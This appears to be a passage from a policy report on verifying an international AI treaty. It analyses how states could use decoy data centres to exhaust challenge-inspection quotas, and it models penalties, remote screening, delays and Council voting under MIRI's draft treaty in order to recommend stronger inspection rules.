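The panel's standard of proof affects honest states as well as guilty ones. Let f be the probability that it wrongly finds staging at an innocent site. If every decoy draws an inspection, the charge in the example has to satisfy sF = $9 million, so an honest host's expected bill for each empty inspection is

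fF = $9 million × f/s.

Suppose inspectors using a loose standard catch 20 per cent of decoys and wrongly condemn 2 per cent of innocent sites. The charge is $45 million, and an honest host pays an average of $900,000 per empty inspection. If they use a stricter standard that catches only 5 per cent of decoys but condemns 0.1 per cent of innocent sites, the charge has to rise to $180 million, but the honest host's average falls to $180,000. Governments may still reject the stricter standard, because a single mistake would cost an innocent state $180 million.

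The panel could avoid judging motive by asking whether the host had explained itself. If the host refused to answer questions before the visit, and inspectors then found something it could easily have explained, the host would pay, whatever its reasons. This would catch some decoys without needing intercepted messages. It would also charge states for keeping lawful secrets, though some might consider that fair.

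#### Would a rich state simply pay?

It probably would, if the violation mattered enough. The necessary charge rises with the host's stake, which only the host knows. If detection would cost it $10 billion instead of $1 billion, the charge in the first example rises from $45 million to $495 million. A government that thought advanced AI would decide its security might value a hidden project at far more than that. Scaling the charge to each state's wealth would help only if richer states always had more to gain from cheating, which is doubtful.

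The host could also refuse to pay. Under the test-ban treaty, the conference of members can suspend a state's rights if it fails to fix a compliance problem in time. A similar rule could back up a charge for staging, but then the threat of losing rights would deter the host more than the charge itself, and drafters might as well start with that kind of penalty.

### Paying in inspections

A host that wastes an inspection with a decoy could owe the inspecting state inspections instead of money. The mildest version of this penalty would restore only the inspection that the decoy used up. Under New START and the CFE Treaty, some failed visits did not count against the quota, and neither treaty required proof of a motive. The inspecting state kept its inspection but was not reimbursed for its air fare.

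Restoring one inspection is too little to deter staging. With a 20 per cent probability of a finding, the host keeps an average of 80 per cent of the benefit, or $8 million from a decoy that cost it $1 million. Suppose instead that it owes k inspections for every proven decoy, and that each of them is as likely to reach the real site as the one it absorbed. Its gain disappears when skV = V − B, which gives

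k = (1 − B/V)/s.

With the same figures, k is 4.5, so the host should owe five inspections, one to replace the inspection it wasted and four more. Unlike the monetary charge, this number hardly changes when the host has more at stake.

| What detection would cost the host | Value of one absorbed inspection | Charge in money | Inspections owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 million | $45 million | 5 |
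| $10 billion | $100 million | $495 million | 5 |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | about $5 billion | 5 |

Owing extra inspections should deter a host from staging decoys more than a fine would, mainly because the host stages them to avoid inspections. The more it has to hide, the more it will dislike the extra ones. Drafters also don't need to know how much the violation is worth to set the penalty, and a rich state cannot pay to avoid the inspections.

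A debt in inspections also burdens an honest state less than a cheating one, whereas a fine costs both the same. If the panel wrongly condemned 2 per cent of innocent sites, an honest state that received 20 empty inspections would owe an average of two more visits a year. Those visits would be a nuisance and might expose some lawful secrets, but there would be no violation for them to uncover.

Accusers would be tempted to allege staging after every empty visit, since success would bring them five inspections. A penalty of one inspection for each claim the panel rejected could discourage this. Accusers would then gain, on average, only from claims with more than a one-in-six chance of success. An accuser with a 20 per cent chance of proving a real decoy would still go ahead, but one with a 2 per cent chance against an innocent site would not.

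Timing is a more serious problem. If the panel needed a year to decide, a host hiding a short violation, such as an AI training run, would finish it long before it faced any penalty. The treaty could provisionally restore one inspection as soon as the team reported that it could find no ordinary purpose for the site, and let the panel decide whether to restore the other four. If the panel later found no staging, the accuser would lose one inspection from the next year's quota.

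What a host owes for staging a decoy would depend on what limits inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no quota, so a visit could not be credited back to one. Under the test-ban treaty, a host found to have staged an event could lose its right to refuse a second inspection while another is in progress, so its next decoy would no longer protect the rest of the country from inspection.

The host should pay for every extra inspection it owes. If the common budget paid, the host could keep draining it even after losing the argument about staging. At $1 million each, five inspections would cost the host $5 million, which is too little to deter a determined cheat but would keep the other members from paying for its decoys.

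## Deciding what must be checked before a visit: from remote sensing to on-site inspection

A penalty for staging a decoy applies only after the decoy has used up an inspection. Remote checks can expose some decoys before a team sets out. A treaty could require staged escalation, starting with cheap, remote checks and moving to more costly and intrusive ones only while doubts remain. For a suspected AI data centre, the accuser could start with satellite images and power data, then look at chip records, ask the host for an explanation, send a small team for a short visit and finally carry out a full inspection.

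Checking sites before a visit saves inspections only if the checks rule out innocent sites more often than guilty ones. The checks also take time, which a violator can use to finish the work or remove the evidence.

### The five steps

#### Satellite images and power data

Satellites are most useful for checking large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellite images reliably reveal data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. The estimate rests on a single open-source project, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 10,000 chips needs cooling towers or large chillers. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

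A satellite image can help to clear a building that seems to lack the power supply and cooling for a large cluster. It cannot prove that the equipment is absent, because some operators put chillers and substations indoors, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out. Images also cannot show chips or what they are doing. When analysts estimated the power of xAI's Colossus site in Memphis from its cooling equipment, they got a range of 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300. Infrared images may show whether a building gives off heat day and night, but satellites are still unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

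Power data have a similar weakness. A constant load of 10 megawatts stands out in a utility's records, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw power around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten note that American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States. The accuser also needs the utility's cooperation, and a site with its own generators may not appear in grid records.

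Old images are available immediately, and new ones might take a few days, or longer under cloud. The accuser can start well before it makes a formal request, and the host need not learn that anyone is suspicious, because the largest AI data centres take up to two years to go from empty land to operation, according to *AI data centers* by the research organisation Epoch AI. The outside of a building reveals little about the host's secrets, and even a perfect analysis of a site may not show who uses it, as Epoch AI acknowledges in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

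#### Chip and export records

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because so few companies make chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could probably trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

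A million chips could fill at most ten hidden sites of 100,000 chips each. If 100 suspicious sites all looked that large, inspectors could tell from the records that at least 90 of them were something else, but they could not tell which ones.

To clear a particular site, inspectors need to know where chips are. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describes a test in which trusted servers measure how long a chip takes to respond, which limits how far the chip can be from them. The test is cheap and nearly immediate, but it gives little information about chips in transit or in a warehouse. It can confirm that registered chips are where their owner says they are, but inspectors cannot use it to clear a building that may contain unregistered ones. Scher and Thiergart also warn that anyone who extracted a chip's private key could fake its location.

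The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, compares what states report with its own findings and with public sources. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) suggests an equivalent in which data centre operators list their chips, servers, networking hardware and cooling systems. Krawec rates this as hard to introduce soon because no international body has the power to demand the lists.

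A registry might cut a search to a day or two from the months investigators might otherwise need to follow sales through several countries. The records would reveal more than satellite images do, including how much computing power a state has and who is buying it. If every operator reports regularly, though, inspectors can check one site's records without alerting the host.

#### A request for an explanation

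*Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, in the Chemical Weapons Convention, sets out a procedure for such requests. A state with doubts about another can ask the Executive Council to obtain an explanation. The Council must forward the request within 24 hours, the accused state must answer within ten days of receiving it, and the Council has another 24 hours to pass the answer on. One exchange can therefore take 12 days.

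If the answer is inadequate, the accuser can ask for a fuller one, and the Council may call for a group of experts to examine the evidence. The accuser can ask for a special session of all the member states if the doubt remains 60 days after the original request, or earlier if it thinks the matter is urgent.

The convention does not require an accuser to use this procedure before requesting a challenge inspection. Members should "whenever possible" try to settle doubts by consultation first, but this is "without prejudice" to the right to request an inspection. Letting the accuser skip consultation seems right when the host could hide a violation within 12 days. However, an accuser in a hurry may use an inspection on something the host would have explained in one letter.

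A host's explanation can clear a site only if somebody can check it. Otherwise the host could use explanations to steer inspectors towards decoys, as it might under the test-ban treaty's 72-hour rule. The host should have to supply evidence such as building plans, electricity bills or a live video tour that inspectors direct. Avellar considers video cheaper than a visit but easier to stage, since AI can now generate a false feed.

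An accuser that requests an explanation also shows the host where it is looking. Asking about a dozen sites at once would partly hide which one worries the accuser most.

#### A short visit

A small team could spend a day at a site and measure vibration, sound and electromagnetic emissions from outside the building, without seeing most of what is inside. Koopmanschap and Barten describe sensors for these measurements as a way to confirm a suspicion about a known place, since the sensors have to be close to it. They may be especially useful for underground sites, which satellites cannot see into.

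Inspectors could also watch a data centre's exits. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) recall that thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. A few people at the gates could at least notice if the host started to remove equipment.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors inside a site protect trade secrets by examining only randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with the monitoring equipment. If 50 of a site's 1,000 racks had been tampered with, a random sample of 45 would have about a 90 per cent chance of including at least one. This works only if the host lets inspectors choose from all the racks.

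Inspectors could also install a power meter outside the chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that such a meter can detect training hidden among ordinary work, such as answering users' questions. The operator's most effective disguise escaped detection for a day about one time in seven, but it nearly doubled the computing power needed to train an equally good model.

Scher and Thiergart expected that a chip's work would be hard to classify from its power use if a state was trying to deceive inspectors. The newer result is encouraging, but it covers only the disguises the researchers thought of, and a government might find better ones.

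#### Full managed access

A full inspection takes place under managed access, meaning agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. Inspectors can count the chips, compare them with the registry, set up cameras, examine records and question staff. They could also look for hidden rooms, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) raises as a danger. At a large site, the inspection could take days or weeks.

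*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready for use now, though it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Inspections are more useful for establishing what equipment is present than what it has been doing. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that states cannot yet verify rules on data centre computations, but could after about five years of serious effort. Their approach relies on special verification hardware and a data centre that both sides have checked. Until both exist, inspectors would need more access, which would expose more of the host's secrets.

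The most sensitive sites would probably have tighter limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, suggests that such sites might have more automated checks and admit foreign inspectors to fewer areas.

### How much screening adds

Without screening, 20 random inspections have a 20 per cent chance of reaching one real site among 99 decoys, as before. Now suppose a remote check clears 80 per cent of the decoys and has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the real site on the list. On average, 19.8 decoys remain. If the real site is still on the list, inspectors choose 20 of about 20.8 sites, so their overall chance is

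0.9 × 20/20.8 = 0.87.

Without screening, inspectors would need 87 inspections to do as well. Their chance of success falls to about 83 per cent if each decoy has a separate 80 per cent chance of being cleared, because in some years more than 20 sites will remain after screening.

Nobody has measured these rates for AI data centres, and a host would try to change both. The table shows what happens if it succeeds.

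| Decoys that the check clears | Chance that the real site stays on the list | Chance that inspectors reach it |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 100% | 20% |
| 80% | 90% | 87% |
| 50% | 90% | 36% |
| None | 90% | 18% |
| 80% | 50% | 48% |
| 80% | 10% | 10% |
| None | 10% | 2% |

If every decoy passes the check, screening is slightly worse than no screening, because it removes no decoys and sometimes clears the real site. If the check has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the real site, it must clear at least 10 per cent of the decoys to be no worse than no screening. The cost of building a decoy that passes therefore matters. A check that makes each decoy ten times as expensive can protect the quota even when those decoys pass, because the host can afford fewer of them.

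Wrongly clearing the real site is the more dangerous error, because extra inspections cannot find it if they all go to sites still on the list. When the check clears 80 per cent of decoys, screening beats random choice only if the real site has at least a 21 per cent chance of staying on the list. A host with one real site can concentrate all its effort on making that site look innocent.

Inspectors would do better to keep watching cleared sites remotely, and reopen a case when new evidence appears, than to set aside visits for them. Using four of their 20 visits on cleared sites would cut their chance of reaching the real site from 87 to 70 per cent. If they had wrongly cleared the real site, those four visits would have only a 5 per cent chance of finding it among about 80 cleared sites.

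#### When another check does harm

Adding more checks does not always help. Suppose a second check has the same success rates as the first and its errors are unrelated to those of the first. It would reduce the number of remaining decoys from about 20 to four, so inspectors could visit every site left. But the real site would have only an 81 per cent chance of staying on the list after both checks, which is lower than the inspectors' 87 per cent chance of finding it with one check.

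With 999 decoys, the chance is 2 per cent without screening, 9 per cent after one check, 40 per cent after two and 73 per cent after three. A fourth check would lower it to 66 per cent. The treaty should therefore let inspectors stop screening once the number of remaining sites is close to the number of visits they have left.

The second check must also use a different kind of evidence, because a decoy that looks right in one satellite image will probably look right in another. Koopmanschap and Barten treat visual evidence and power data as independent, so a building that looks ordinary may still draw an unusual amount of power. But a well-funded host could try to manipulate both, and the combined result would then be less reliable than these figures suggest.

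### What delay costs

Daley writes that if monitors detect a prohibited run only after someone has trained and copied the model, they provide "information, not a warning". As a rough illustration, suppose a hidden run lasts 54 days, the period for which Meta published data on training Llama 3, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026). If suspicion is equally likely to arise on any day of the run, and inspectors arrive d days later, the chance that the run is still under way is 1 − d/54.

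An eight-day delay leaves inspectors an 85 per cent chance of arriving in time. If screening has given them an 87 per cent chance of choosing the real site, their overall chance of catching the run is 74 per cent. A 17-day delay lowers that to 59 per cent. The run would be over by the chemical convention's 60-day mark.

Screening is still much better than sending inspectors immediately to 20 random sites. On these assumptions, inspectors could wait up to 41 days before their chance of catching the run fell to 20 per cent. This comparison assumes that the check works as intended and enough teams are available. If all the decoys passed the check, waiting would only lower the chance of catching the run.

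A treaty can make delay less harmful by prohibiting something that outlasts the training run. If it bans unregistered clusters as well as unauthorised training, the chips remain evidence after training has finished. To hide the violation, the host would then have to move thousands of chips while satellites and perhaps inspectors watched the gates, instead of just deleting some files.

#### Deadlines and exceptions

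Under the following timetable, a full inspection would start eight days after the accuser's formal request. The accuser may have watched the site for months before making it.

| Time after the request | Step | When the accuser may skip it |
|---|---|---|
| Days 0 to 3 | Inspectors check satellite images, power data and chip records together | The site is too small for satellites to identify or lies underground |
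| Days 3 to 6 | The host explains itself while the team travels | An insider reports a run in progress, or images show equipment leaving |
| Days 6 to 8 | Inspectors watch the exits, take samples and meter the power for a day | The host has refused to explain, or has moved equipment |
| From day 8 | Full managed access begins | The earlier steps have settled the matter |

The host gets three days to explain, as under the test-ban treaty, because ten days would take almost a fifth of a 54-day run. Any council vote should take place during those three days. When a deadline passes without an adequate answer, the case should move automatically to the next step, so that the host gains nothing by stalling.

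The host should also have to preserve its records and leave its chips in place from the moment it receives the request. Breaking that rule would itself be a violation, and may be easier to prove than the original suspicion.

Exceptions are necessary because the early checks don't work for every site. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. Each centre could be too small for satellites to identify, so a treaty that required satellite evidence first would shield these centres from inspection. Insiders may be a better source of evidence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that a secret network would need tens of thousands of nodes, and that its operators could not be sure every technician would stay silent.

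But the two sides would argue about whether an insider was credible or a truck was carrying chips. To avoid this, the treaty could let the accuser go straight to full access in four of its 20 inspections without giving a reason. The accuser could use these four against a fast-moving violation or at a site that the checks had wrongly cleared, and use any left over for ordinary cases. The host would know that it could still face a full inspection after passing the remote checks. These inspections would also expose its lawful secrets at short notice, but no more than four times a year.

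Short visits need a separate quota, larger than the one for full inspections. If both kinds of visit counted equally, a decoy that reached the third step would still use up an inspection.

### Automatic triggers

All of these steps assume that some state is willing to make an accusation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new three-layer international inspectorate as a way around this. They studied 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties during a 2026 research project at Uppsala University.

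A monitoring network forms the base, collecting data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, along with whatever operators volunteer. Inspectors visit sites after an anomaly or at a state's request, and they visit the most important sites routinely. An unusual pattern of computing can also trigger a challenge inspection automatically. The argument for the automatic trigger is that states do not request challenge inspections when the violator has a powerful ally.

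They do not give examples, but the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 16 years passed without a request, which fits their concern. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026), from the same project, offers some support for giving the job to an international body, since such bodies carry out nine of the 13 challenge verifications in the database. These are mechanisms in treaties, so the count does not show how often anyone used them or whether automatic triggers would work.

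An automatic trigger would remove one advantage of decoys. If a sensor starts the process, no government has to defend an inspection that finds nothing, and the accused state has nobody to retaliate against.

If inspectors had to visit all anomalies in the order they appeared, however, the host could trigger inspections whenever it liked. It could stage 20 anomalies in January to use up a quota of 20, then begin its real violation in February with no risk of a visit. It would need far fewer decoys than if inspectors could choose which sites to visit.

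Innocent anomalies could exhaust the quota too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts. If the network monitored 1,000 sites and each had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm every month, it would produce 120 false alarms a year. Keeping them to 20 a year would require a monthly rate below 0.17 per cent. A less sensitive trigger would reduce false alarms to that level but miss more violations. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave calibrating the trigger for later work.

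An anomaly should trigger the remote checks automatically, and inspectors should choose at random among the cases that remain after those checks. The inspectorate could reserve half the inspections for these cases and the other half for states' requests, so that a burst of staged anomalies could not use up both halves. It should also give little weight to data that operators volunteer, since the host state controls what they send.

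The trigger would still be useful under these limits because a violator's friends could not stop a case from opening, and a cautious government could wait for the remote check results before deciding whether to support a visit.

### Better monitoring and the host's secrets

Daley warns that analysis that detects a prohibited training run can also reveal much else. Successive compliance reports may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and patterns of chip failures may show how reliable a country's computing base is. The host must also consider what future AI systems might learn from data that inspectors store today.

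He describes how this can become a cycle. A state that fears spying limits the data it provides, so the other side is less sure that the state is complying. Opponents of the agreement then use that doubt to demand more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of spying. A better sensor may therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

Screening extends this problem to more sites, because inspectors examine many sites briefly instead of a few closely. To clear 80 decoys and lawful sites, they have to collect data on all 80. The host may also have honest reasons to refuse a power meter or withhold chip records, so a refusal is weaker evidence of guilt than it first appears.

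Daley's remedy is "filterability", meaning that inspectors can establish whether a site complies without learning its other secrets, and the host can check what they collected and kept. For example, a power meter could report only whether it had detected training, and never send the raw readings abroad. He accepts that some information will still leak, and that nobody has shown such a system would withstand a hostile state.

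Deleting the data on every site that passes would protect an innocent host, but inspectors may need those data to reopen a case if the check wrongly cleared the real site. One compromise would be to keep a sealed copy in the host's country under two locks, one for each side, and open it only if new evidence appeared. The copy should be destroyed after a fixed period, perhaps two years, before better analysis makes it much more revealing.

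States would also need to know how well the checks work before relying on them. Daley recommends joint tests by governments, laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists, with the methods kept secret where necessary and the error rates published. Such tests could replace the assumed 80 and 90 per cent with measured figures. Some of the examiners should try to defeat the checks, since testing only ordinary buildings would reveal little about how a check performs against decoys. They would have to repeat the tests regularly, because a host could learn from each case which sites the checks clear.

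## Testing a draft AI treaty against a decoy campaign

By late November 2026, no AI agreement gave states the right to inspect one another, and no government appeared to be negotiating one. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. They also agreed to open a channel for AI incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes both steps as confidence-building measures, not arms control, because they include no means of verification or enforcement.

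Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and Trump still opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Inspection quotas for AI therefore exist only in proposals.

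### The draft's terms

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appears on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher credited the treaty work to himself and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 computing operations. It would also require states to keep every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in a declared facility, where a new international agency would monitor it.

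Under *Article X*, any member state may ask the agency for a challenge inspection. The inspection requires "credible information about dangerous AI activities" and the approval of a majority of the Executive Council. The host must then give access within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and inspect any people or vehicles leaving it. The agency may carry out at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one state's territory, but the Council can change that limit by majority vote.

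*Article III* gives the Council 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members. Each member has one vote, and none has a veto. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, the article does not stop the accuser or the accused from voting.

The draft treaty's challenge inspections are modelled on the convention's, but two changes help a state with decoys. The Council has to approve each inspection instead of voting to block it, and the number of inspections each year is limited.

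Scher published the later version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, with David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta in November 2025. Part of the reasoning it gives is that without a credible threat of detection, states may fear that their rivals will cheat. It also cuts the time for answering a request for clarification from the convention's ten days to five, because digital developments spread quickly. Its notes give no calculation for the figure of 20. The original draft describes many of its numbers as guesses and its authors as "not well-versed in international law", so it would be unfair to treat the text as a finished treaty.

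The later version also reduces the Council to two members, the United States and China, and requires both to agree to an inspection or a new limit. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps that rule. Either country could therefore refuse every request to inspect it and would not need decoys. The simulation below uses the original draft, which makes inspections harder for a host to avoid.

### A year under the draft

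Suppose a host has 61 buildings that look like secret data centres, of which one is real and 60 are decoys. The limit of 20 inspections and the 15-member Council come from the draft. The following figures are illustrative.

- The real site has 1,600 H100 chips. The later version estimates that 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations, so 1,600 could reach the prohibited 10^24 in the same time.
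- The chips are in place from January or arrive on 1 July. In both cases they stay until the end of the year.
- The accuser requests four inspections a month and chooses at random among the buildings that nobody has visited. A visit to the real site always exposes it.
- Inspectors leave a camera at each building they clear, so the host cannot move the chips there later.
- Twelve Council members support the first requests and three oppose them. After every four visits that find nothing, one supporter starts to abstain. Approval needs eight votes, a majority of all 15 members.
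- An inspection costs $1 million and the agency has $25 million for inspecting this host. Each decoy costs the host $1 million.

The table covers a year in which the chips are in place from January and no visit finds them. The last column gives the chance, calculated in advance, that inspectors would have reached the real site by that point in the year.

| Month | Inspections left | Votes in favour | Money left | Chance of having reached the real site |
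|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 16 | 12 | $21 million | 7% |
| February | 12 | 11 | $17 million | 13% |
| March | 8 | 10 | $13 million | 20% |
| April | 4 | 9 | $9 million | 26% |
| May | 0 | 8 | $5 million | 33% |
| June to December | 0 | 7 | $5 million | 33% |

By the end of May, the host has spent $60 million on decoys and the agency has spent $20 million on inspections. The accuser has used its whole quota. It has also lost its majority, since only seven members would support another request. The quota and the majority run out at the same time because of the assumed numbers. If the accuser had lost votes faster, inspections would have stopped earlier.

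A host can do much better by waiting. If it leaves all 61 buildings empty until July, inspectors use up the quota on 20 of them. The host then moves its chips into one of the other 41, where inspectors have no chance of finding them that year. In the remaining six months, 1,600 chips could complete a training run about 26 times the prohibited size, or 13 times if they worked at half speed.

The result also depends on the assumption that there is only one real site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that a state breaking an agreement would hide the violation, for instance by spreading the training over many sites. Spreading it out would give inspectors a better chance of finding part of it.

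### Changing one rule at a time

The next table repeats the year with four changes, applied first separately and then together. The calculations treat averages as exact and round to whole sites, so the differences between rows are more reliable than the percentages themselves.

| Rules | Chance if the chips are there from January | Chance if they arrive in July | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
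| The draft as written | 33% | 0% | The host's choice of date |
| Eight inspections held until July | 33% | 16% | The host does not wait for the reserve to run out |
| Remote screening | 90% | 65% | The host cannot fool the checks |
| One inspection restored for each proven decoy | 41% | 4% | Experts can prove staging quickly |
| One inspection allowed for every two alerts | 33% | 0% | The Council does not approve the extra inspections |
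| All four changes | 90% | 90% | The host cannot fool the checks |

#### A reserve

If the accuser makes 12 visits by the end of March and holds the other eight until July, 49 buildings are still uninspected when the chips arrive. The eight visits then have a 16 per cent chance of finding the chips. Holding visits back does not help against a host that started in January, because the accuser still makes 20 visits to 61 buildings.

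It also fails if the host can see when the reserve is gone. At four visits a month, the last eight inspections run out at the end of August, and the host could move its chips in September without risk. The accuser would have to use the reserve at unpredictable times, as in the inspection games discussed earlier, and keep at least one inspection until late in the year.

#### Remote screening

If screening works at the same rates as before, the checks clear 80 per cent of the decoys and have a 90 per cent chance of keeping the real site on the list. If the chips are there from January, 12 decoys remain and inspectors can visit every site on the list. They miss the real one only if the checks wrongly cleared it. At $20,000 per building, the checks cost about $1.2 million and save at least seven inspections at $1 million each.

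If the chips arrive in July, the 12 visits made by the end of March find nothing, which leaves eight inspections. The agency repeats the checks in July, when ten decoys pass and the real site has a 90 per cent chance of passing. If it passes, the agency can visit eight of the 11 sites, so the overall chance of inspecting the real one is 65 per cent. Screening therefore leaves some inspections in reserve even if no one planned to hold them back.

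International inspectorates already rely heavily on remote monitoring. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, calculates that they use it eight to nine times as much as states that inspect each other directly.

Of the four changes, screening helps most, but its success rates are the most uncertain assumption in the simulation. If the checks remove no decoys from the list, the chance of detection falls to 30 per cent for chips in place from January, slightly worse than with no screening, and to zero for chips that arrive in July. If the checks remove most of the decoys but have only a 20 per cent chance of keeping the real site on the list, the chance of detection is 20 per cent for the January chips and 15 per cent for the July chips.

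A 90 per cent chance of keeping the real site on the list may be optimistic, because the site is so small. The later version of the draft estimates that intelligence services can probably locate data centres with as few as about 10,000 H100s. The real site has only 1,600, so inspectors would have to rely more on power data, chip records and insiders than on satellites.

#### Restored inspections

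Suppose experts can prove staging after one visit in five, and the accuser then gets that inspection back at the host's expense and loses no support on the Council. The accuser can then make 25 visits on average instead of 20, which raises its chance from 33 to 41 per cent. At four visits a month, it has only one or two left after June.

The earlier section on costs suggested that a host should owe five inspections for each proven decoy. With a 20 per cent chance of proof, each visit to a decoy would restore one inspection on average, so the quota would stop shrinking. This would not improve the result in this simulation, because the Council would still stop approving requests after about 25 visits. If the owed inspections needed no further vote, the accuser could continue at four visits a month and reach 48 by December, with up to a 79 per cent chance of success.

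All of this depends on the experts deciding quickly. If they take a year, the accuser gets its inspections back too late, and the results are the same as under the draft.

#### A quota that rises with alerts

A quota of 30 per cent of unresolved alerts, with a minimum of 20 inspections, would still allow only 20 here, because 30 per cent of 61 alerts is 18. The table therefore uses a quota of one inspection for every two alerts, which allows 30.

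Even so, the accuser makes no extra visits, because it loses its Council majority after 20 visits. If the Council kept approving requests, the $25 million would pay for 25 visits, which would give a 41 per cent chance. If the agency also had enough money for 30 visits, the chance would rise to 49 per cent. Raising the quota alone is therefore a weak remedy, although it is the most obvious one.

#### All four together

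With all four changes, inspectors have about a 90 per cent chance of reaching the real site whether the chips arrive in January or July. Screening accounts for nearly all the improvement. Restored inspections help mainly in the July case, where they let inspectors visit all 11 remaining sites instead of eight. The separate reserve adds nothing once screening has left inspections unused, and too few alerts remain after screening to raise the quota above 20.

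The other changes still help if screening fails. If every decoy passes the checks and the chips are there from January, the full package gives inspectors a 37 per cent chance of finding them, compared with 30 per cent for screening alone. The Council again stops the inspectors by no longer approving requests. If it kept approving them and the agency had about $31 million, the chance would be 55 per cent.

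### Would the Council raise the limit in time?

The draft treaty lets a majority of the Council change the limit of 20. If members cannot reach consensus within 24 hours, they vote, so the Council could raise the limit in about a day.

However, the same majority that can raise the limit also decides whether each inspection goes ahead. In the simulated year, the accuser could win a vote to raise the limit in March, with ten members in favour. By June, it has only seven votes for either a higher limit or another inspection. Raising the limit early doesn't help, because the Council stops approving requests after 20 empty visits even if the limit is higher.

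So the limit of 20 matters less than it seems, because a majority that wants to continue can raise it. Decoys mainly wear down the majority's willingness to continue.

The result therefore depends heavily on the definition of a majority. Article III requires "a majority" to approve a challenge inspection, but elsewhere refers to a majority of members "present and voting". The simulation uses the stricter reading, under which an abstention counts as a vote against. If abstentions don't count, the accuser needs only four votes to defeat three opponents, and the Council would keep approving requests until 36 visits had found nothing.

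Under that reading, with a higher limit and enough money, the accuser's chance rises to 59 per cent if the chips are there from January and to 32 per cent if they arrive in July. This change to the voting rule takes only three words, and in the simulation only screening and owed inspections that need no further vote help more.

#### What the host's allies could do

Under the stricter reading, eight members can prevent an increase by voting against it or abstaining. The host may be one of them.

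Six members may be enough to stop inspections, because the quorum rule requires two thirds of the Council, or ten of its 15 members, to take part. If six stay away, the others can neither approve an inspection nor raise the limit. In the simulated year, three members oppose inspections from the start and three former supporters have lost interest by the end of March. If all six stayed away in April, inspections would stop with eight still unused, and the accuser's chance would be only 20 per cent.

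The draft's safety valve lets a majority change the inspection limit, which presumably includes lowering it, so with eight votes the host's friends could reduce it to the number of inspections already made. Half of the ten elected seats change every year, so an accuser cannot assume that this year's majority will last.

A host with few allies would face another danger. If inspections fail, the draft allows states to take "Protective Actions" on credible evidence that another state is trying to develop superintelligence. These can include sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. A convincing decoy might provide that evidence and provoke an attack on an empty building. This risk gives the host a strong reason not to stage decoys and other states a reason to want inspections to keep working.

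### A checklist for drafters

The simulation suggests several changes to Article X and the rules around it. A drafter could use the same points to review another agreement.

- **Voting.** Count only the votes cast and exclude the accuser and the accused. Let an inspection go ahead if too few members attend. A vote to block inspections, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention, would be safer still.
- **The limit.** Let the Council raise the number of inspections during the year but not lower it. If the number rises with alerts, apply the increase automatically.
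- **Screening.** Require remote checks before most inspections, and repeat them when activity at a site changes. Allow exceptions for small sites and urgent cases. Use measured error rates to decide how much to rely on the checks.
- **Cleared sites.** Keep a camera or seal at each one. In the simulation, the host could otherwise have moved its chips into a building that inspectors had already crossed off.
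- **Surveillance.** Start watching the exits when the accuser makes its request. Article X allows this only after the agency has called for an inspection, so the host could remove equipment while the Council debates.
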